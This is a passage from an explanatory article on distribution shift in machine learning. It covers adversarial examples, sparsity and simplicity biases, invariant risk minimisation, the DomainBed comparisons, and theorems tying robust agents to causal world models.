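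With the wider range, the plan with the smallest average distance moves each training point x to 1.01x. That distance is about 0.01 × √(d/3), so it grows with the square root of d. It is 0.18 at d = 1,000 and 14.4 for a colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels. If the error can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the shift raises it by at most 0.018 at d = 1,000, where D_1 gave no information. For the full frame the limit is 1.44, so the bound again gives no information.

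Chen and Xia also found that the usual estimate of the transport distance is too high in high dimensions, and they derived a correction. Their theory also applies to a model's internal features, where distances may be smaller. But the bound can only be as tight as the limit on the model's steepness, and a model that responds to many inputs at once can be very steep.

### How small changes add up inside a model

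Take a model that computes a linear score from pixel values between 0 and 1:

s(x) = a_1 x_1 + ... + a_d x_d.

The smallest step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, which is invisible. Raise every pixel with a positive weight by one step and lower every pixel with a negative weight by one step. Each change now pushes the score the same way, and the total movement is

(|a_1| + ... + |a_d|) / 255 = d × (the average size of a weight) / 255.

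Suppose all the weights have the same size, a, and the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. With ALVINN's 960 inputs, the aligned change moves the score by 3.8a, which is half the score's ordinary standard deviation. With an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values, it moves the score by 590a, which is six times the standard deviation. Real pixels are correlated, so the score ordinarily varies more than this and the comparison is less extreme.

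Images altered in this way to cause an error are called adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed the linear explanation for them in 2014. In their best-known demonstration, an imperceptible change made a network trained on ImageNet label a panda as a gibbon. Over such small distances, deep networks are often close enough to linear for the same sum to apply, even though they are not linear overall.

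Small changes add up to a large one only when they align with the weights. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the ImageNet score moves by only about 1.5a. Adversarial examples therefore show how much harm a tiny shift can do when someone chooses it for that purpose, but not that a new camera or a change in the weather will have the same effect.

Defences against such attacks are still only partly effective. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best networks of 2024 still misclassified about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Zhao warned in July 2026 that a guarantee of robustness may depend on a stated set of changes that an attacker can make, called a threat model, and that natural shifts can fall outside this set.

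### Where the differences average out

High dimension does not always make a shift more harmful. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) calculated the exact test error, rather than a bound, for some simple models. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the shift changes their variance in each direction. The target is a linear function of the inputs, with noise added to the training labels.

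For ordinary linear regression with m training examples, where m is larger than d + 1, the error is

σ² × d/(m − d − 1) × the average of r_i/λ_i.

Here σ² is the noise variance, and λ_i and r_i are the variances of the training and test inputs along the i-th direction. The formula averages the ratios r_i/λ_i, whereas the density ratio multiplies across coordinates. If the standard deviation of every input grows by 1%, each r_i/λ_i is 1.0201 and the error rises by 2%, whether d is ten or ten million, provided that m grows with d.

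The formula also shows which shifts increase the error. Suppose the training inputs have variance 2 along a third of the directions and variance ½ along the others. If the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the total variance is unchanged but the error rises by half, because more of the test variance lies along directions in which the training inputs varied little. A shift towards the directions with high training variance can reduce the error. For example, it falls by a third if the test variance is 8/3 along those directions and 1/6 along the others.

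The main results are for random-feature regression, a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so training adjusts only the output layer. Tripuraneni and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units grow in proportion. Once there are more hidden units than training examples, adding further units never increases the error under Q, as long as the inputs keep the same overall scale. Adding units also either narrows the gap between the errors under P and under a harder Q or leaves it unchanged. Classical theory would suggest the opposite, since its bounds loosen as a model becomes more flexible.

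In the same setting, the error under Q is an exact linear function of the error under P as the number of hidden units varies. The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one, so on a hard shift, any reduction in error under P comes with an equal or larger reduction under Q. Measurements on image benchmarks show similar linear relationships. The relationship is exactly linear only when training without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), but it stays nearly linear with a moderate amount. With fewer hidden units than examples, it is far from linear.

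These results hold in a much simpler setting than the one ALVINN drove in. The correct output is the same linear function of the inputs everywhere, so examples from one region carry information about all the others. The shift also leaves the mean of the inputs unchanged, and the inputs contain no shortcuts.

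## When few relevant features or smoothness make generalisation possible

If the correct answer is a linear function of the inputs, examples from one region determine the answers everywhere else. Weaker assumptions can also be enough, but every method needs some assumption. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in 1946. In the version of his example that Aaronson and colleagues use, something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue, but the two hypotheses predict different colours from 2030 onwards.

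Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date, since which colour words need a date depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter, so they would find green the more complicated idea. Goodman's solution was to trust the words that people have used in successful predictions in the past.

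The same problem arises for the cat-and-dog classifier whose training photographs all have a red corner pixel. Let x be the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog) and y the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow). Let z equal x when the pixel is red and the opposite of x when it is yellow, so that x and z are always equal in training. If the learner receives x and y, the sensible rule, which outputs x, needs one input, and the perverse rule, which outputs z, needs two. If the learner receives z and y instead, the perverse rule needs one input and the sensible rule needs two. A preference for simple rules therefore helps only if the input variables already make the sensible rule the simpler one.

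Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner receives information about the world through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, and they prefer rules that depend on as few features as possible. If the features are the date and the kind of stone, they prefer "green", which depends only on the stone, to "grue", which depends on both. This makes the assumption explicit enough to support a theorem, though it does not refute Goodman.

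### A guarantee for rules that use few inputs

Suppose the true rule uses at most k of the d inputs, and the learner considers only rules with the same limit. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, any such rule that fits them all will also have a low error under Q, as long as the inputs used by the true rule or the learned rule have the same joint distribution under Q as under P. The other inputs can change in any way.

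The result holds because whether the two rules disagree about a case depends only on the inputs that at least one of them uses, and there are at most 2k of these. If these inputs have the same joint distribution under P and Q, the rules disagree equally often under both. The classic theorem limits how often they disagree under P, so the same limit applies under Q.

The required number of examples is

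m ≥ C × (v + k log d)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

where ε is the error one is willing to accept, δ is the probability that the sample is misleading, and C is a constant. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, v, measures the flexibility of the rules available once the k inputs have been chosen. It is the largest number of points that these rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "is x above a threshold?", v is 1. A threshold can put any single point on either side, but it can never put the lower of two points above it and the higher one below.

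The term k log d arises because the learner doesn't know which k of the d inputs matter. There are at most d^k ways to choose them, and the logarithm of that number is k log d. Going from a thousand inputs to a million therefore only doubles the term. For linear rules that use five inputs, v is 6, and the paper's bound on the VC dimension of the whole class, 4v + 10k ln d, is about 370 for a thousand inputs and 715 for a million. For linear rules that can use every input, the VC dimension rises from 1,001 to 1,000,001.

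P and Q do not have to match exactly. Suppose that every event that depends only on the inputs the two rules use, and has a probability of at least ε under Q, is at least r times as likely under P as under Q. The theorem then needs roughly 1/r times as many examples. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 independent inputs shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. Guaranteeing an error of 1% would take about 490,000 times as many examples as without a shift if the rules used all 1,000 inputs, but about 2.4 times as many if they used only ten between them. The theorem is a large improvement on bounds that add a distance between P and Q, because those bounds also count changes to irrelevant inputs.

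The training and test distributions would need to agree on more than the inputs that the true rule uses. The perverse rule about cats and dogs is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel, even if the mix of cats and dogs has not changed.

A limit of one input would exclude that rule, but a limit on the number of inputs cannot exclude a bad rule that is as sparse as the good one. Steering by the grass takes no more features than steering by the lane lines. If both rules fit the training data, the theorem covers both, but it covers the grass rule only on roads where grass and lane lines occur together as they did in training, which was not the case on the bridge. Nobody knows in advance which inputs the true rule uses, so the training data alone cannot show which changes are safe. Choosing between the two rules requires more information, such as the data from contrasting roads that invariance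 methods use.

### Finding the relevant inputs in practice

The logarithm in the theorem applies to the number of examples, not the amount of computation. There are about 8 × 10^12 ways to choose five inputs from a thousand, and 8 × 10^27 from a million. Aaronson and colleagues leave open how to find explicit algorithms for their more general setting, where the relevant quantities are combinations of inputs.

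A common computational shortcut is an L1 penalty, which penalises the total absolute size of a model's weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. Aaronson and colleagues tried this on 2024 US census survey data. They trained a linear classifier on 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. Of the 711 columns in the data, 287 came from the features usually used for this task, and the rest came from features that might or might not be relevant. The team varied the strength of the penalty and averaged the results over five random splits of the Californian data.

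| Columns used | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The figures give equal weight to accuracy on high and low earners. Adding columns beyond about 100 made almost no difference to accuracy in California but eventually lowered it by more than nine percentage points in Texas, so a test on Californians alone would not have revealed the problem. Models with very few inputs did badly in both states.

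The denser models also relied on columns whose distributions differed more between the states. This fits the theorem but does not test its condition, because the team compared columns one at a time and does not know which inputs the true rule uses. Part of the loss may also come from how the team prepared the data, since columns for categories that occurred only in California were zero for every Texan, and any weight on them was useless for Texans.

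### From single inputs to combinations

Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes can make a rule that used one input depend on all of them, and the first layer of a neural network mixes its inputs in this way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to "subspace juntas", rules that depend on only k weighted sums of the inputs. P and Q must have the same joint distribution over the sums that the true and learned rules use, but can differ in every other direction.

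This extension requires much more data. There are infinitely many possible weighted sums, so counting the choices no longer works. For rules built from a fixed number of polynomial conditions, which include many standard neural networks, the VC dimension is at most proportional to kd, apart from terms that do not depend on d. Going from a thousand inputs to a million then multiplies the data required by about a thousand, whereas for single inputs it only doubled the second term. Aaronson and colleagues show that growth in proportion to d is unavoidable, because even a linear classifier with a single weighted sum has a VC dimension of d.

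Some restriction on the rules is also essential. Suppose a fixed rule labels an input 1 if the whole-number part of one weighted sum is odd, and 0 if it is even. The VC dimension is 0 when the weights are also fixed, but infinite once the learner can choose the direction of the weight vector. For points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, the learner can produce any list of labels by choosing an angle whose cosine has those labels as its binary digits.

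Neither theorem applies directly to recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. A pedestrian covers thousands of pixels, and which ones depends on where the person stands. Any single pixel could have almost any colour with or without a pedestrian in view. A weighted sum of pixels that detects someone on the left of the frame misses the same person on the right. A model would therefore need separate sums for different positions, sizes, postures and clothes, and k would no longer be small.

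A rule such as "brake if there is a person ahead and the gap is short" is sparse in its features, but another component must first compute those features. If the detector misses people at night, its outputs no longer determine the correct action, and the theorem does not apply. Most of the difficulty in perception is therefore in obtaining features that keep their meaning under Q.

### Which rules networks choose by default

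The theorems show what a preference for sparse rules would achieve, but not whether ordinary training has such a preference. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied a related preference, for low-degree functions. Their inputs are all −1 or 1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term. In this coding, the sensible rule about cats and dogs is x, which has degree 1, and the perverse rule is xy, which has degree 2. If y is always 1 in training, the two rules agree on all the training data.

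Abbe and colleagues proved that, of all the functions that fit the training data, several simple kinds of network learn the one with the least weight on high-degree terms. They also trained a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on functions of 15 inputs, leaving certain combinations of input values out of the training data. In all three of their main tests, it learned something very close to the lowest-degree function. Other architectures showed a weaker tendency to do this. A network with this tendency would learn the sensible rule about cats and dogs without being instructed to.

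High dimension strengthens this bias toward simple rules in one of the models, the random-feature network, which trains only its output layer. The squared size of the weights needed to learn a term of degree j grows at least in proportion to d^j, where d is the number of inputs. Adding inputs therefore increases the weights needed for complicated rules more than those needed for simple ones.

The lowest-degree function can also be wrong. Let three people vote for (1) or against (−1) a motion, and suppose that the first two never both vote against it in training. The majority is

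½(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − x_1x_2x_3),

which has degree 3. A function of degree 2 matches it on every vote in the training data:

½(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 − x_1x_3 − x_2x_3).

If the first two voters then oppose the motion and the third supports it, the second function gives 1, so the motion passes with one vote in three.

The preference for low-degree functions also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied inputs that can take more than two values. When they encoded the values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, random-feature models still learned the lowest-degree function. When they encoded them as integers, neither these models nor Transformers did so reliably. Goodman's point about the choice of words therefore also applies to the choice of encoding.

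The size of a network's weights is another measure of simplicity. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained a small network to return three numbers unchanged, using 400 examples near four corners of a cube. It also gave the right answers near the other four corners. Networks that the team trained to give wrong answers there had larger weights. The team also proved that if the true rule is simpler, by a fixed margin, than every other rule that fits, then training with a penalty on complexity finds it. The learned rule's excess error under Q shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples.

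Generalisation depends mostly on that assumption, because a built-in preference can make up for missing data only when it suits the problem. Returning the input unchanged is about as simple as a task can be, but in the voting example the true rule is not the simplest one that fits the data, at least if we measure simplicity by degree.

### Smooth functions outside the training range

Smoothness can also make a function's values in one region determine its values in another. A holomorphic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values on a small interval determine how it continues beyond that interval. *Into the danger zone*, by Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, gives conditions under which this makes extrapolation from finitely many examples possible. In the paper's setting, each input varies independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 in training, but has a wider range in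 use. As in the earlier example of a range 1% wider, nearly all test points may lie outside the support of P when d is large.

The condition has two parts. First, the inputs must be ordered so that later ones matter less and less, with their influence falling fast enough to offset any widening of their ranges. Second, the total widening must stay within a limit, and inputs that matter more count more towards the total. The limit depends on how far the function continues smoothly before something such as a division by zero interrupts it.

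If the condition holds, there is a method whose largest error anywhere in the wider region is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

plus a term for noise in the training labels. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the influence of later inputs falls faster. For p = ½, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. The exponent does not contain d. The guarantee holds for every Q within the wider region, including one that never produces an input from the training range. A bound that adds a distance between P and Q could not give this, because the distance stays the same however much data one collects.

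Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". With a single input, a polynomial can fit a holomorphic function with an error that shrinks exponentially as its degree rises. Outside the training range, however, small errors in the data can also grow exponentially. If they shift a fitted polynomial of degree 20 by at most 0.001 within the training range, they can shift it by as much as 524 at the edge of a range 25% wider. Preventing this means accepting a much slower rate than the exponential one. With very many inputs, the error already shrinks at this slower kind of rate inside the training range, and widening the range moderately need not slow it further. Learning is still no faster than it would be with one input.

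One of their test functions illustrates the condition. It is a product with one factor for each input, and the i-th factor is a constant divided by x_i + 1 + 2i². Moving the first input from −1 to 1 halves its factor, while the same move in the tenth input changes its factor by only 1%. With 32 inputs, the theory guarantees that the error shrinks to zero as the training data grows if all the ranges are up to 1.34 times as wide as in training. The error shrinks much more slowly as the ranges widen towards that limit. Ten times as much data cuts it by about 61% for ranges 1.1 times as wide, but by only 29% for ranges 1.2 times as wide.

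In their experiments, polynomials did better than this, with the error still shrinking steadily at 1.8 times the training range. Later inputs can move much further because they matter less. The error also kept falling when the range of the i-th input was i^0.8 times as wide as in training, or 16 times as wide for the last of the 32 inputs. The theory guarantees this only up to about seven times for the last input.

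The team also trained ordinary neural networks on standard engineering formulas. For a six-input model of an electrical circuit, the error fell in proportion to about m^(−0.4) inside the training range and m^(−0.19) when every range was 1.3 times as wide. Ten times as much data reduced the error by 60% in the first case and 35% in the second. In another test, networks learned to predict the pressure of a fluid in porous material whose permeability varied smoothly. Their error on materials with sudden jumps in permeability also fell as the training set grew, though slowly.

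The theorems do not fully explain these results. The methods in the proofs require the width of the test ranges in advance, and they use specially constructed networks that nobody uses in practice. The ordinary networks had no information about the test ranges.

### Why images may not meet the smoothness condition

In image recognition, it is unclear whether any ordering of the inputs makes the later ones unimportant. A natural choice is principal components, which are directions in pixel space ranked by how much the images vary along them. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained networks on images with some of these directions removed. On TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a network given only the top directions, which hold 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy, while one given only the bottom directions,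 which hold 20%, reached 55%. Even directions with very little variation can matter. In CIFAR-10, the last 1,024 of the 3,072 directions hold 0.02% of the variation, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that such directions are still useful for classification, though not when it has to withstand small deliberate changes to the image.

The condition may still hold, because a direction can contain information that a good classifier doesn't need. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports that the top directions are the most predictive for tasks such as recognising objects and estimating depth, but that the middle and bottom ones also work remarkably well. So there might be an accurate rule that hardly depends on the middle and bottom directions. But the redundancy makes it harder to know which rule a network has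 learned, because rules that rely on quite different directions can all fit the training images.

Object labels also change abruptly, which a holomorphic function cannot do. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van goes from absent to present within a few frames. A network's estimated probability of a pedestrian can be smooth, but it may have to rise so steeply that it leaves little of the budget for widening.

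The most serious mismatch is in the training data. The theorem assumes that every input varies independently over its whole range, so each part of the training region eventually receives examples. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and their pixels vary together. The bridge where ALVINN failed produced a combination of ordinary pixel values that was absent from the training road, and a guarantee about wider ranges does not cover new combinations like this.

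## Whether models must capture causes and invariances

ALVINN's training road gave no reason to prefer the lane lines to the grass, but a second road might have. If the grass had predicted the correct steering 99% of the time on one road and 90% on the other, while the lane lines did equally well on both, the grass would have been the less reliable guide. Several methods build on this idea. They require training data from more than one environment, meaning a set of conditions such as a particular road, hospital or camera, and a record of which environment each example came from. They then search for a relation between input and label that is the same in every training environment, since such a relation may also hold in a new one.

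*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers usually shuffle all their data together, which discards information about how the data differ between sources. In its example, a classifier must tell cows from camels, and 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another's. The pooled data show only that cows usually stand on green pasture. Researchers can see that the strength of this link varies if they keep the two sets separate.

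### Why causes are the natural candidates

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the role of causes with three variables. X_1 is a cause of Y, the quantity to predict, and X_2 is an effect of Y:

X_1 = noise with variance v, Y = X_1 + noise with variance v, X_2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

Suppose that v is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear predictions of Y are then as follows.

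| Inputs used | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1.00 X_1 | 1.00 X_1 |
| Effect only | 0.95 X_2 | 0.98 X_2 |
| Both | 0.09 X_1 + 0.91 X_2 | 0.05 X_1 + 0.95 X_2 |

Only the rule based on the cause is the same in both. Ordinary training selects the rule that uses both inputs because it has a lower mean squared error (0.91 instead of 10 at v = 10). But if something outside the system sets X_2 to a million, that rule is wrong by about 900,000, while the rule based on X_1 is as accurate as before.

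An outside change of this kind is called an intervention. Intervening on X_1 or X_2 does not change the process that produces Y from its causes, so the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a predictor stays valid under all such interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y. But stable relations need not be causal. The ideal gas law holds in every laboratory, yet it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes the others.

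### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this idea into a training objective for neural networks. It divides the network into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which makes a decision from the features. Writing R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), on condition that in every environment, no other classifier using the same features would do better than w.

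Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version therefore fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (the slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

If scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of that error with respect to the scale is not zero, and the training loss adds a penalty for it, weighted by the constant λ.

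The team tested this on coloured handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

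A network that relies on colour cannot satisfy the condition. The best log-odds to assign to a red digit are ln 4 ≈ 1.4 in one training environment and ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in the other, so any single value is too high for the first or too low for the second. For shape, the best value is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in both environments.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
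| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points, to within about six points of a network given no colour information.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a related method, risk extrapolation, which directly penalises differences in error between training environments. A network that relies on colour is wrong on 20% of digits in one training environment and 10% in the other, whereas one that relies on shape is wrong on 25% in both. The method favours the network that relies on shape, despite its higher training error, because its error is the same in both environments. However, when some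 environments are noisier than others, the method can force the network to do equally badly everywhere.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that IRM should not help under pure covariate shift, which covers a large class of problems. In these problems the relation between the whole image and the label is already the same in every environment, so IRM's condition excludes nothing. With the coloured digits, by contrast, the most likely label for a red 3 depends on the environment. ALVINN's bridge was a covariate shift, and if grass had lined every training road, neither method would have had any variation to use.

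### An environment for every misleading dimension

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. Each input is a mixture of hidden features, some of which have the same relation to the label in every environment. The other d_e features are misleading because, although they also predict the label, their average values for each label vary between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments.

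If the mixing is linear and E is greater than d_e, IRM finds the ideal predictor, which ignores the misleading features. If E is d_e or less, the best solution to the IRM objective uses those features and has a lower training error than the ideal predictor.

Suppose that two roadside cues, grass and a fence, both indicate the correct direction with the same amount of noise. Their average strengths are 1 and 2 on one road, and 2 and 1 on another. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has strength 3 on both roads, so it looks like an invariant feature. On a third road, where both cues have strength 1, the sum falls to 2, so it is not invariant. The only weighted sum that is equally strong on all three roads gives both cues zero weight. With d_e cues there are d_e weights, and each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy.

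This makes high dimension a problem again, and a more serious one than in the sparsity theorem, where the data required grew only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Here each extra dimension of misleading features requires another environment, which is a whole dataset collected under new conditions. The number that matters is d_e, the count of misleading dimensions, rather than the ambient dimension d, because enlarging an image adds pixels but no new cues. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect d_e to be far larger than E for complex data such as images. A thousand misleading dimensions would require 1,001 environments, while the usual image collections for this research have between three and six. The coloured digits were an easy case, with two training environments and one misleading feature.

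The original guarantee for IRM was even more demanding, requiring at least d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With ALVINN's 960 inputs and r = 30, it would require at least 962 roads. Arjovsky and colleagues called the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

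When the mixing is non-linear, as it is in photographs, high dimension also hides the failure. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses the stable features near the training environments and switches to the misleading ones everywhere else. The share of training inputs on which it departs from the ideal predictor is at most

exp(−d_e × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε, a number above 1, sets how far "near" extends. For d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 in 10^14, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor behaves like an ordinary network on almost every input. If the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough, it is nearly always wrong. The same holds for risk extrapolation and similar methods. The construction proves that these objectives cannot rule out such a predictor, though not that training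 would ever find it.

### Ordinary training as a rival

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods of this kind beat ordinary training on realistic images. Published comparisons were hard to trust because research groups used different networks and often did not explain how they had chosen settings such as λ. The paper introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training and IRM. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each run held out one environment for testing and trained on the others. The study tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and test environment, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

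They compared three ways of choosing the settings. The figures are average accuracies over the seven datasets.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Spare examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

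No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

Results on the coloured digits show why choosing the settings is difficult. When the settings were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% across the three environments and ordinary training averaged 52.0%. When they were chosen using data from the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can remove the shortcut, but networks that use colour score better on held-out training examples, and choosing settings by those scores favours ones that leave the shortcut in place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider tuning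 on the test environment a fair method, because those data are not available in practice.

DomainBed is an incomplete test of the invariance idea. In six of its seven datasets, the environment changes how the images look but probably not the correct label for a given image, and IRM offers little benefit in that case.

Later comparisons have found some gains, mostly modest. The benchmark study *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews a later version of DomainBed with 14 methods and concludes that earlier improvements came largely from inconsistent evaluation. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method, GMoE, although some of that lead may come from a different underlying network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation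 Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three of the DomainBed datasets. It kept the pretrained part of the network frozen to isolate the effect of the training objective. With that part frozen, ordinary training reached only 62.2% on PACS, against 85.7% in DomainBed, where training could adjust the whole network.

### A theorem about robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its architecture or training. The weak results of invariance methods therefore do not show that a model does not need causal knowledge.

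A causal model here consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility as a result. Its regret, δ, is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and random mixtures of these interventions.

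If δ is zero for all these shifts, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the utility. If δ is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that driving slowly is 3 units better than driving fast on an icy road and 1 unit worse on a dry one. A perfect driver who cannot see the surface should slow down once the probability of ice exceeds ¼. Now tell the driver that someone ices the road with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If the driver switches to slow at q = 0.1, the natural probability of ice, π, must satisfy

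0.1 + 0.9π = ¼, so π = 1/6.

Next, we force the temperature below freezing and dry the road with probability q. If the driver switches back to driving fast at q = 0.5, the probability of ice when we force frost is ½. We can therefore infer from the driver's choices that frost causes ice, and how strongly.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the model. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply a less complete model.
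- The variables must include all common causes, and the best decision must depend on the environment.
- The decision must not affect the environment. This excludes driving, where steering changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that does so.
- A few finely tuned environments are exceptions.

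The agent is allowed to know which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unknown shifts is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

The main objection is that the theorem takes the causal variables as given. Ice and frost were specified from the start, and the interventions acted on them directly. A camera supplies millions of pixel values, and pixels do not cause one another. The theorem implies that a robust driver's decisions encode how ice depends on frost, but it does not show how a network could learn from images that ice and frost exist. It also does not require a network to store anything like a diagram of causes, only that someone could work one out from its decisions.

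The result also limits what a learner can infer from data. According to Richens and Everitt, a learner that has to adapt to changes in both the inputs and the labels must know whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. It generally cannot determine this from a single distribution, however many examples it has. Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can help, because a change in the labels alters the inputs only if the labels cause them.

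Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reached a related conclusion while requiring only that the agent's regret be low on average, not in every case. The agent bets on how often an action will lead to a particular state in n attempts. If it sees the full state, one can estimate the transition probabilities from its bets with an average error of at most about 1.7/√n + 1.5δ, where δ is the average regret. This bound assumes one choice of the constants and leaves out a term that shrinks as 1/n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, it is about 0.03. Nayebi also showed that an agent that sees only part of the state must remember whatever the bets depend on, though an agent need not represent distinctions that its tasks never test.

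### From pixels to causal variables

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) identified the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations as the missing step. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) explains that this step has two parts. The learner must undo the unknown process that turned the variables into pixels and find out which variables cause which.

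Passive observation is not enough to identify hidden variables without further assumptions. If two hidden variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating the pair gives two new variables with exactly the same distribution, so it is impossible to tell from any number of images which pair generated them. An intervention can distinguish the pairs, because changing one true variable by itself changes both of the rotated ones.

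Recent theorems establish what different kinds of intervention reveal about hidden variables. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that interventions setting a variable to a fixed value can identify the hidden variables up to order and scale. Less complete interventions leave each variable mixed with a few others. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) allows each environment to change an unknown set of variables. It also requires strong interventions, guaranteeing full recovery only if they cut those variables off from their causes and are sufficiently diverse.

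*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) shows that pairs of images taken before and after random interventions can be enough to recover the causal variables, even without labels for what changed, provided that every variable has a chance of changing alone. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses image sequences and can recover quantities such as an object's rotation in three dimensions, but it requires labels for which variables each intervention targeted.

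These are advances over assuming that the causal variables are given, but most of the experiments use simulated images. The true causal variables behind real photographs are hard to obtain, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes, so the learned variables usually cannot be checked against them. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers more realistic simulations in which the variables are known.

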